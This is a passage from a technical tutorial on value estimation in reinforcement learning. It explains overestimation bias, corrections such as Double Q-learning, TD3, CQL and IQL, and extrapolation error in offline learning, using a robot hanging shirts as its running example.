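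Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents this. With Monte Carlo returns, the target at A is 0, so w shrinks at every update. With a separate number for each state, raising V(A) leaves V(B) unchanged, and V(A) settles at 0.99 × V(B). With on-policy data, updates at B are frequent enough to keep w from diverging. Adding a target network doesn't prevent divergence if the data contain only steps from A, because the critic then fits w to 1.98 times the frozen copy's value, and w nearly doubles at every refresh.

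In the humanoid maze, every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be above 0. In 14 of Abraham and colleagues' 15 one-step runs, the average estimate rose above 0 and kept growing, reaching magnitudes above 900. With the inequality penalties, the estimates stayed in the possible range. The one-step runs had all three parts of the deadly triad, but they also used a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate, which can push estimates up even without the triad.

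## Why choosing the highest estimate overstates value

Picking the highest estimate can overstate value because every estimate contains some error, and the highest one is probably highest partly because its error raised it. The resulting excess, called *overestimation bias*, appears even when each estimate is right on average. It may have raised the values in the humanoid maze.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

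Suppose a critic estimates the value of every action in a state, with errors that average zero. Let a* be the action with the highest true value.

1. Whatever the errors are, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for a*, since a* is one of the actions.
2. The same must hold on average, so the average highest estimate is at least the average estimate for a*.
3. The errors average zero, so the average estimate for a* is its true value, which is the highest true value in the state.

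With E for the average over the errors and Q̂ for the estimates, this gives

E[maxₐ Q̂(s, a)] ≥ maxₐ E[Q̂(s, a)]

The two sides are equal only if no other action ever gets a higher estimate than a*.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. The highest averages 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100. Singh and colleagues' shirt robot picks the movement with the highest estimate from eight candidates, so the average under the same assumptions would be 1.42. If all eight movements were worth 0.7 and the critic's errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, the target would average 0.77. Similar movements tend to have similar errors, so the real overestimate is probably smaller.

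Waltz and Okhrin (2022) point out in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* that the bias is largest when the actions are almost equally good. With two actions and errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best action on average by 0.56 if the actions are equal, 0.20 if one is better by 1, and 0.05 if it is better by 2.

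Decision analysts call the same effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006). A company that estimates the worth of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect that project to be worth less than estimated, even if its analysts are unbiased. In one example, three options are all worth 0, the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate for the chosen option averages 0.85. This gap shrinks as the options' true values move apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected a simulation error in 2007.

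Smith and Winkler propose correcting this with Bayesian methods, which move each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the analyst should halve each estimate's distance from the expected average. The highest of ten estimates then falls from 2.18 above that average to 1.09, which is the chosen option's average true value. This correction depends on how widely the true values vary, and that information is seldom available to a reinforcement learning agent.

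Choosing the highest estimate can overstate value even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider a state with m equally good actions whose value estimates have errors that add up to zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever caused the errors. They also fitted curves to exact values for ten equally good actions, leaving out different points for each action. The highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves, which passed through every point used to fit them, overestimated more because they were less accurate between those points.

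### How bootstrapping enlarges the excess

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified systematic overestimation as a major reason why Q-learning failed with neural networks and similar methods. They calculated its size for m equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. The m errors divide this interval, which has length 2ε, into m + 1 gaps of equal average length. The highest error is therefore on average one gap below the top, at

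ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The target multiplies this overestimate by γ, so its excess is γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). With ten actions (m = 10) and γ = 0.99, the excess is 0.81ε.

This is the excess from a single update, but the critic learns it and then uses it in later targets. Let c be the excess that the maximum adds to each estimate of the next state's value, and b the excess that the critic has already learned. In a task that never ends, the next target is too high by γ(b + c), so the critic settles when b = γ(b + c), or

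b = γc/(1 − γ)

For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.9, almost a hundred times the original excess. With ten actions, evenly spread errors of at most 0.122 produce a c of 0.1. The total is the same kind of sum as the accumulated errors in long tasks, and taking the maximum gives all its terms the same sign.

When the learner stores its value estimates in a table, their noise fades as it gathers data and lowers its learning rate, so the bias eventually disappears. A neural network's estimates keep some error, so choosing the highest one still tends to pick an overestimate.

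### Actor-critic methods

A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, so an algorithm cannot compare them all. Methods such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) train a policy network to output actions for which the critic's value estimate is high. Each update moves the policy a little in the direction that raises this estimate fastest. That direction depends partly on real differences in value and partly on the critic's errors, so the policy drifts toward actions that the critic overestimates.

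Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this produces overestimation. They compare two small updates of equal size from the same policy, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values. The first leads to policy P and the second to policy T. Then:

critic's value of P ≥ critic's value of T ≥ true value of T ≥ true value of P

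The first inequality holds because P comes from the best small step according to the critic. The last holds because T comes from the best small step according to the true values. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underestimate T on average. Together they mean that the critic overestimates P, the policy the algorithm actually uses.

### Using a second critic

The maximum uses the same estimates twice, once to choose an action and once to evaluate it. In 2010, a method from van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, divided these jobs between two critics, A and B:

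1. After each step, pick one of the two critics at random to update.
2. If it is A, find the action â with the highest estimate Q_A(s′, â) in the next state.
3. Update Q_A toward r + γQ_B(s′, â). If it is B, swap the roles.

If the two critics' errors are independent, an error that made A choose â does not affect B's estimate of â. For the ten worthless actions, the target then averages 0 instead of 1.54. But A sometimes chooses an action that is worse than the best one, and B's estimate of that action is right on average, so the target's average is too low whenever the actions differ in value and A can make mistakes.

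Double DQN, from van Hasselt and colleagues, applies the idea to neural networks without training a second one. The current critic chooses the action, and the target network, its older copy, evaluates it:

r + γQ_old(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

Here argmax means the action with the highest estimate. The copy shares most of the critic's errors, and just after each refresh the two are identical, so the target is then the same as in ordinary Q-learning.

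Fujimoto and colleagues found that the same trick hardly helped in actor-critic methods, because the policy changes so slowly that the current and older networks are nearly alike. Training two separate critics worked better but still left some overestimation, since both learned from the same data and from each other's targets. Their method, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), therefore uses the lower of two estimates:

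r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

Both critics learn from this target. The policy chooses a′, and target networks estimate its value. TD3 also adds a little noise to a′ to reduce the effect of narrow peaks in the error, and it updates the policy only once for every two critic updates.

The table compares the average result of each rule, assuming the two critics have independent, normally distributed errors. The second example uses the half-hung shirt, where pushing is worth 0.7 and regripping 0.4. For simplicity, the action in the last row is critic A's top choice, though a real TD3 policy only moves gradually toward such actions.

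| | Ten actions worth 0, error SD 1 | Push or regrip, error SD 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True highest value | 0 | 0.70 |
| A chooses and evaluates | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| A chooses, B evaluates | 0 | 0.63 |
| A chooses, lower of A and B | −0.05 | 0.52 |

In the shirt example, taking the lower estimate causes an error three times the size of the one it was meant to fix.

### Ensembles and truncated distributions

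Larger groups of critics, called *ensembles*, allow finer control. Averaging four independent critics halves the noise and so halves the excess, from 1.54 to 0.77 in the ten-action example. Averaged-DQN averages past copies of one network, which are not independent, so it reduces the excess less. Maxmin Q-learning takes each action's lowest estimate across several critics, then uses the highest of these. Adding critics lowers the target, but only in steps, since critics are added one at a time. Waltz and Okhrin average the values of all actions that a statistical test does not find significantly worse than the top one. The test's significance level controls how far the result falls below the plain maximum.

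*Distributional* critics estimate the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, use a correction from an earlier method called TQC. They draw samples from two such critics, discard a fixed percentage of each critic's samples, starting with the highest, and build the target from the rest. If the samples follow a normal distribution, dropping the top 10 percent lowers the average by about 0.2 standard deviations, and dropping the top 20 percent lowers it by about 0.35.

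### What the first corrections achieved

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN on 49 Atari games, a favourable case for DQN because the games contain no randomness, and found that it overestimated values in all of them. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, switching to Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7, even though the settings had been tuned for DQN. The switch did not help in every game. In Centipede, for example, the score fell from 63 to 21.

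Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 by removing one component at a time. When they stopped taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 3,305 to 1,837 on the one-legged Hopper. It rose slightly on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793.

Later measurements suggest why the effect varied. In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report these average errors near the end of training, where a positive number means overestimation:

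| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | +428 | +102 | +315 | +391 |
| TD3 | −187 | −238 | −23 | −82 |

On HalfCheetah, TD3 underestimated value by more than twice as much as DDPG overestimated it, and the two methods' average returns were almost the same, at 10,105 and 9,958. On Ant, TD3's average return was about six times DDPG's.

### Separate networks do not always play better

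Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated values in every one of 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge. They went back to the 2010 method and trained two critics that shared all but their final layer. Each critic chose actions for its own targets, and the other evaluated them. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved the score in 47. The average score over the middle half of results rose by 31 percent.

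Two completely separate networks reduced overestimation much further and often underestimated values, but their typical score was only 23 percent above Double DQN's. Giving each network its own half of the data lowered the estimates again and made the agents play substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that less bias does not necessarily mean a better policy. Making two networks more independent also affects how well each one learns, because separate networks cannot share what they learn about the screen, and splitting the data leaves each with fewer examples.

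### Overestimation through similar states

Even without noise, a network can overestimate values because it treats neighbouring states alike. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop called the *self-reinforcing trap*. In a typical Q-network, all actions share the layers that process the image, but each has its own output. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward, and reaches a similar-looking state s′. The update raises Q(s, a) and, because the two images are alike, also raises Q(s′, a). The estimates for other actions at s′ do not rise as much.

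The maximum at s′ is then more likely to select a, so the next target for Q(s, a) includes the increase that the last update caused. If the learner keeps replaying this step and Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a) rise together, both approach r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 could produce an estimate near 100, as if the agent would receive that reward at every step forever.

As evidence, the researchers counted how often the best-rated action in the next state was the one the agent had just taken. In the Atari game Alien, which has 18 actions, this happened far more often than it would by chance. Repeating an action from one frame to the next is often the right choice, so the count alone doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong. But if the mechanism is common, a second critic may not remove it, since two similar networks trained on the same images would probably make the same mistake.

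### Corrections based on variance

A more variable estimate leaves more room for overestimation, so a correction can scale with the variability. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, trains one critic to output both an average μ and a standard deviation σ for its one-step target. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the target becomes

r + γ[μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′)]

The policy also tries to maximise μ − βσ. Özalp proves that a large enough β prevents overestimation, under assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but the formula for it depends on quantities that the learner does not know. In practice, the best β has to come from trial and error. These are average scores near the end of training for four of the nine tasks:

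| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| Lunar lander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

The best correction strength varied by task, from the strongest for Hopper to none for the lunar lander. Özalp found that scores suffered on some tasks because the critic still overestimated value, and on others because it underestimated value. On eight of nine tasks, the method with the best β for that task beat a version that used the minimum of two critics' estimates, although that version had no comparable setting to tune.

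The correction also changes the agent's objective, because part of σ comes from real randomness in the task rather than from error. In a simple navigation task where a danger zone sometimes imposed a penalty, agents with a higher β detoured around the zone even though the direct route had a higher average return.

### What underestimation costs

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because a policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors don't spread through later targets. But avoiding an action also leaves its low estimate uncorrected. Suppose an agent has accurately estimated the value of one action at 0.5 and has rarely tried another whose true value is 0.6. Two critics estimate the second action's value at 0.45 and 0.75. Their average is correct, but if the agent uses the minimum, it stays with the first action and collects no data that would correct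 the error.

Researchers call this *pessimistic underexploration*. It is worst for unfamiliar actions, because critics tend to disagree most about them. Özalp therefore argues that a correction should respond to randomness in the targets and not to a lack of data, since an agent needs to visit unfamiliar states to learn about them.

The 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues includes a less pessimistic method that mixes TD3's minimum with a single critic's estimate and trains two policies to explore more widely. On HalfCheetah, it reduced underestimation from TD3's 238 to 47 and raised the average return from 10,105 to 12,137. But a related method that underestimated by 245, about as much as TD3, also reached 11,187, so less underestimation can explain only part of the improvement.

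Overestimation can occasionally help by drawing the agent toward actions it would not otherwise try. But it is a poor substitute for deliberate optimism, which adds a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimation appears only after the critic has updated an estimate, so it can favour actions the agent has nothing left to learn about.

### When the excess is harmless

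If every estimate is too high by 9.9, the actions keep the same ranking, so the policy doesn't change. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

In most tasks, though, the excess varies from state to state. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single option worth 0.70, and another leads to a state with ten options worth 0.65 each. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, taking the maximum adds about 0.08 to the second state's value and nothing to the first's. The second action then looks better, at 0.73 against 0.70, although it is worse. Actions that end the episode have no excess, because their targets contain no estimate. If every other action is overestimated by 9.9, ending the episode for a reward of 5 looks worse than continuing for no reward.

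An agent that keeps collecting data can correct some of these errors. If the critic's estimate for regripping the shirt is 0.8 when the true value is 0.4, the agent will regrip more often, fail more often than predicted, and lower the estimate. This works only if the agent tries the action and its failures affect the target. With one-step targets, this may take a long time because the critic may overestimate the value of the next state too.

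In the example with an excess of 9.9 everywhere, the target is too high by 0.99 × (9.9 + 0.1) = 9.9, which matches the critic's error. The average TD error is therefore zero, and more experience of the same kind does not correct the excess. The DQN agents overestimated in all 49 Atari games even though they collected new experience throughout training. A Monte Carlo return would reveal the excess, but it also requires the action to have been taken, and a learner with a fixed data set cannot try new actions.

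## Values for states and actions missing from the data

A critic outputs a value for any action, including actions missing from its training data. No recorded outcome has corrected such a value, so it can be wrong by any amount. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*, which covers states and actions that are absent or rare in the data.

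*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions whose values the learner needs. It depends on the policy, so recordings of a slow, careful operator cover a similar policy well but a fast one poorly. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as supported in a state if its share of the actions recorded in that state exceeds a small threshold.

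### How a guess becomes a training target

Extrapolation error enters the critic through the one-step target, r + γQ(s′, a′):

1. The learner takes a recorded step, with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
2. The policy proposes an action a′ for s′, which may differ from anything the operator did there.
3. The critic outputs a number for s′ and a′, even if the data never pair the two.
4. The learner moves Q(s, a) toward r plus γ times that number.

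The estimate for the pair (s, a), which is in the data, is therefore based on a guess about an action nobody took.

Suppose an action is a single number, the force applied to the hanger, where positive numbers are pulls and negative numbers are pushes. The data contain only forces between −1 and 1. In state s′, the chance of success is 0.2 at −1, 0.4 at 0 and 0.6 at 1. A linear critic, Q = 0.4 + 0.2a, fits these values exactly. The robot can also pull with a force of 3, and the critic estimates the value of that pull as 1.0, or certain success. But a pull of 3 tears the shirt, so its true value is 0.

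A policy that picks the highest estimate picks 3. With no reward on the way and γ = 0.99, the target for the recorded movement that led to s′ is then 0.99. Using the best recorded pull instead, the target would be only 0.594. Ten steps further back, the estimate is still about 0.90. Every TD error along the way is zero. More recordings of pulls between −1 and 1 would not change the estimates, because the line already fits them.

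The error can also compound. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) explains that raising the estimate for a recorded action also tends to raise the estimates for nearby unrecorded actions, which raises the next target. An unrecorded action can then act like state B in the deadly triad. For example, if Q = w × a, every recorded action is 1 and the policy picks 3, then with a discount factor of 0.99, raising the estimate for the recorded action by 1 raises the next target by 2.97. A positive w therefore grows without limit even when every reward is 0.

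Fujimoto and colleagues list other causes of inaccurate value estimates besides missing data. When an action's results are random, a few recordings can misrepresent what usually follows it. Training also gives most weight to common state-action pairs, so the critic may fit rare ones badly even when the data contain them.

### Unfamiliar states

Unfamiliar actions cause trouble during training, but unfamiliar states do so only later, when the policy is used. The one-step target evaluates the critic only at next states recorded in the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training therefore never uses a value for an unfamiliar state, though it may use values for unfamiliar actions in familiar states.

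The robot can reach unfamiliar states once the policy controls it. If no operator ever dropped the shirt, no training target involves a shirt on the floor. When the robot first drops one, the actor and critic must both extrapolate from images of shirts in the air. Restricting the robot to recorded actions does not help, because under Ni and colleagues' definition a state outside the data has no supported actions. Small errors make such states more likely, since a slightly unusual movement leads to a slightly unusual position, where the next movement will probably be worse.

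An unfamiliar action can lead to a familiar state. A pull somewhat harder than any recorded may bring the hanger to a position that appears in many recordings. A familiar pull may also end in a new position if the cloth slips.

### The same data, a different agent

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much extrapolation error can matter by training DDPG on data from another DDPG agent. The learner had to control Hopper, the one-legged robot, but could not act during training. They used three kinds of data:

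- **Final buffer:** everything an agent experienced in a million training steps, with strong random noise (0.5) added to its actions for variety.
- **Concurrent:** the experience of an agent that trained for a million steps with weaker noise (0.1), while the learner trained alongside it on the same data.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from a fully trained agent.

In all three conditions the learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The result is most surprising in the concurrent condition, where both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet there was a large gap in performance in every trial. The two agents had different initial networks, and only one of them chose the actions. When the data came from a trained expert, the learner soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, and it failed to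 learn.

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the concurrent experiment with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, and the passive agent generally failed there too. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew as training continued.

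They then tested whether bootstrapping caused the passive agent's poor performance. When the passive agent learned from the active agent's targets, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active agent, but the gap in scores shrank only a little. In another test, they gave the passive agent an exact copy of a well-trained network, froze the active agent and continued training the copy on the active agent's data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy learned from Monte Carlo returns, which contain no estimates. Bootstrapping evidently amplifies the problem, but a network's errors about rarely recorded actions are enough to ruin a policy that uses its estimates to choose actions.

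### Correction by trying the action

An online agent that overrates a pull of 3 will try it, tear a shirt and record a value of 0. A straight line fitted to all four points then gives that pull a value of 0.17 instead of 1.0. The correction is only partial, because the line now slopes downward and the critic rates a pull of −1 highest, although it was the worst of the original three. A more flexible critic could fit all four points.

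Before the correction arrives, the error can do damage even online. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, gave a critic a large learned description of each state and action as extra input. On the four-legged Ant, returns dipped sharply whenever the value estimates jumped. They solved this by limiting the estimate in the target to the range of estimates for pairs in the data:

r + γ × clip(Q(s′, a′), lowest, highest)

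In the pull example, the limit is 0.6, so the target falls from 0.99 to 0.594. But the policy would still choose a pull of 3, and an offline agent would never get data showing that this tears the shirt.

The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of the passive Atari agents' training data came from their own play, and it disappeared at 50 percent. An offline agent has no data from its own play, so its designers have to decide in advance how it should treat unfamiliar actions.

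### Restricting the choice to recorded actions

The direct solution is to leave unrecorded actions out of the target. For a table of values, Fujimoto and colleagues' *batch-constrained Q-learning* uses

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over the actions a′ that the data contain in s′

In the pull example, it picks 1 and gets the correct target of 0.594. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the data-collecting policy from any state in the data, provided that each action always has the same result and every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded continuation. One recording of each transition is enough. If results are random, a single recording could be lucky, and the proof no longer applies.

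A robot rarely repeats a state or a movement exactly, so the practical version, BCQ, trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data. The model proposes n candidate actions for a state, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. The agent imitates the data when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow. The target also gives more weight to the lower of two critics' estimates, which penalizes future states where the critics disagree. Singh and colleagues' shirt robot uses a similar idea with its eight candidates.

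BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all of Fujimoto and colleagues' tests. One test used only 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and had noise added to its other actions. Plain imitation outperformed BCQ only on the clean expert data.

BCQ misses improvements that require new actions. With a small Φ, it will not find a pull of 2, even if that pull would succeed 80 percent of the time. BCQ also depends on its generative model. If operators pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a poor model may average the two and generate an action that steers into the obstacle.

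### Lowering the estimates instead

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues, leaves the policy free and changes the critic. It adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

loss = α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average (TD error)²

The penalty lowers the estimates for actions the policy favours and raises the estimates for actions in the data. Where the policy and the data agree, the two effects cancel. For a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate that minimizes this loss:

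Q(s, a) = target − α × [π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of choosing a, and β(a|s) is the share of a among the recorded actions in s.

Suppose operators pushed the half-hung shirt in 90 percent of recordings and regripped in 10 percent, while the policy does each half the time. With α = 0.05 and correct targets of 0.7 for pushing and 0.4 for regripping, the estimates become 0.72 and 0.20. The policy's estimated average value is then 0.46 instead of 0.55. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes this average a lower bound on the policy's true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high, as it is for pushing.

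Without the term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions, every estimate would be a lower bound, but the average in the example would fall further, to 0.41. Levine and colleagues note that this simpler penalty tends to underestimate values far too much.

The proof assumes that every action appears in the data. If an action doesn't, the formula divides by zero, and when estimates are stored in a table, nothing stops that action's estimate from falling. In a neural network, the result depends on how strongly the action's estimate moves with those of similar actions in the data. A common version of CQL replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth form of the maximum, so the penalty mainly lowers the highest estimates.

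CQL undervalues good actions that are rare in the data. In the example, if regripping were really worth 0.8, CQL would estimate its value at 0.60, and the policy would still favor pushing. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the size of the underestimate, before α scales it, as the sum of (π − β)²/β over the actions. In the paper's experiments with two simulated two-legged robots, which mixed expert data with random data, CQL did worse as the random share rose.

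### Estimating the best recorded action

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an unrecorded action while training its critic. It estimates the value of the best recorded action in a state by training V on the Q values of recorded actions, using a lopsided squared error:

loss for V = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

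The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when V is higher than Q(s, a) and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, the loss gives an underestimate nine times the weight of an overestimate of the same size, so V settles near the top of the recorded values. Statisticians call this value an *expectile*. Training then fits Q to the target r + γV(s′) using the ordinary squared error.

For the half-hung shirt, where pushing is worth 0.7 and regripping 0.4, V settles at these values:

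| τ | Push in 2 of 3 recordings | Push in 1 of 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.403 |
| 0.7 | 0.647 | 0.407 |
| 0.9 | 0.684 | 0.425 |
| 0.99 | 0.698 | 0.550 |

With τ = 0.5, the method is SARSA on the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, it becomes Q-learning restricted to those actions. The method needs both V and Q because lucky outcomes, as well as good actions, would raise an expectile of the raw outcomes. Q first averages over the outcomes of each action, and V then uses an expectile of those averages to estimate the value of the best action.

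IQL's value estimates leave out any action better than the best one recorded, and the last column shows that they also barely reflect a good action that is rare. Raising τ gives rare good actions more weight but makes training harder. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ lowered IQL's total return by 16.2 percent. Kostrikov and colleagues set τ to 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for running robots.

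IQL trains its policy by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those with a high advantage. The policy can still choose actions outside the data. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) defined a region meant to contain 95 percent of an imitation policy's actions. A policy trained with advantage weights chose actions outside that region 31.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for plain imitation.

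### Evaluating only the data-collecting policy

A learner can avoid unrecorded actions by estimating the value of the policy that collected the data. It uses the SARSA target, where a′ is the operator's next recorded action. After training, the learner improves on that policy once by favouring the actions with the highest estimates.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that a single step of policy improvement, kept close to the data, beat the published results of more elaborate methods on much of D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets. They argue that evaluating a new policy on old data is very noisy, and that repeatedly optimizing against the results magnifies the noise.

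The data collector's later mistakes lower the values. Suppose a maze has ten junctions, and a wrong turn at any of them ends the attempt. If the collector chose at random between two paths at each junction, the value at the start is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, although a perfect policy would always succeed. At the first junction, the right turn still has a higher value than the wrong one, but the difference is so small that ordinary errors in the critic can hide it.

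Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this on a small U-shaped maze with one good recording and 99 random ones. The one-step method's values faded too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor, while IQL's values were close to the correct ones. Their results on D4RL show the same contrast. These are average scores per task, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100 for the running robots, and the maze scores are success rates in percent:

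| Method | Nine running tasks | Six ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 | 17 |
| One improvement step | 76 | 21 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 |

The running data contain many nearly optimal attempts, so one round of policy improvement is enough. The data for the larger mazes contain few or none, so the agent has to combine pieces of different recordings. The one-step method never succeeded on the two largest mazes.

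The final improvement can also choose an unfamiliar action. The copied Atari agents that learned from Monte Carlo returns made this kind of improvement without a constraint and collapsed. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever another action's estimate exceeds the recorded action's estimate or falls less than a set margin below it. They give the penalty more weight in successful episodes, so that the critic doesn't learn to rate an action above others merely because a bad operator often took it.

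### What pessimism costs

*Pessimism* means deliberately lowering value estimates where the critic is uncertain or lacks data. In a table, the learner can do this by subtracting a penalty b at every update:

Q(s, a) ← r − b(s, a) + γ × average V(s′)

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses a method of this form that counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. The penalties add up along the chain, just as residuals do. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 at every step of an endless task lowers the value by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If returns lie between 0 and 1, this reduces even the largest possible value to 0.

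Lin and colleagues measured the effect of CQL's penalty on a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. The policy chose the fewest actions outside the marked region with a penalty weight of α = 2, but succeeded most often with α = 10. When the weight rose above 10, success fell and the policy moved no closer to the data. Lin and colleagues think a very strong penalty lowers all estimates together, leaving too little difference between the estimates for good and bad actions.

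The pattern of a critic's penalties may matter more than their size. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that a mildly pessimistic critic can generalize worse than a very pessimistic one if its penalties break a symmetry of the task. Suppose an arm has to reach targets in a circle around it, but most recordings have targets on the left. Pessimism then lowers the values of movements to the right, although they are mirror images of movements that work. Weltevrede and colleagues recommend training the policy to act consistently on rotated copies of a situation. In their tests with IQL and CQL, this worked better than adding the rotated copies to the training data.

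Ni and colleagues object to pessimism when a policy will keep learning after deployment, because offline training can make some actions so unlikely that they are hard to recover later, a problem called pessimistic underexploration. They want offline training to keep uncertain actions available and to produce agents that remember what happened and correct themselves, but they offer no decisive experiment to support this. Kostrikov and colleagues' results suggest that a constrained policy can still improve substantially. After a million steps of online training, IQL's average success rate on the six ant mazes rose from 62 to 79 percent, and CQL's from 25 to 39. On three tasks with a simulated hand, however, CQL's average fell from 10 to 3.

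### Telling helpful unfamiliar actions from harmful ones

A pull of 1.2 and a pull of 3 are both missing from the data, but a uniform penalty treats them alike. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, try to separate such cases with a method called DOSER:

1. Add noise to the proposed action and let a diffusion model, trained on recorded actions, remove it. If the result is far from the original, the action counts as unfamiliar.
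2. Predict the next state with a learned model of the task, and use a second diffusion model to check whether that state is familiar.
3. Count the action as helpful if the predicted state is familiar and worth at least as much as the state the best supported action would lead to. Otherwise count it as harmful.
4. Push the estimates for harmful actions toward the lowest possible value, R_min/(1 − γ), where R_min is the smallest reward. Move the estimates for helpful ones toward the best supported action's value plus the predicted gain.

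The second step is the weak point. The model was trained on pulls between −1 and 1, so it may predict that a pull of 3 will leave the shirt neatly hung. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on this model as a limitation.

DOSER averaged 93.2 on the nine D4RL running tasks, compared with 77.6 for CQL and about 77 for IQL. (Wang and colleagues' table gives IQL's average as 83.3, but its nine listed scores average about 77.) An earlier method, A2PR, which keeps the policy close to good recorded actions, reached 93.0. When Wang and colleagues penalized all unfamiliar actions equally, DOSER averaged 91.6. Sorting those actions into helpful and harmful therefore added only 1.6 points, so most of the gain over CQL must come from other parts of the method, such as better detection. DOSER had a clearer lead on two tasks in which a robot hand turns a pen, averaging 83.6 compared with 72.7 for the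 next best method.

In *Frictional Q-Learning*, Kim and Lee (2026) classify unfamiliar actions by the direction in which they differ from recorded ones, instead of by their predicted results. They treat the recorded actions in a state as points on a surface. Small changes along the surface produce actions that resemble the data, so they train a generative model to propose those actions and avoid ones that leave the surface. They also cite a worst-case bound on extrapolation error that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bound a hundred times larger.

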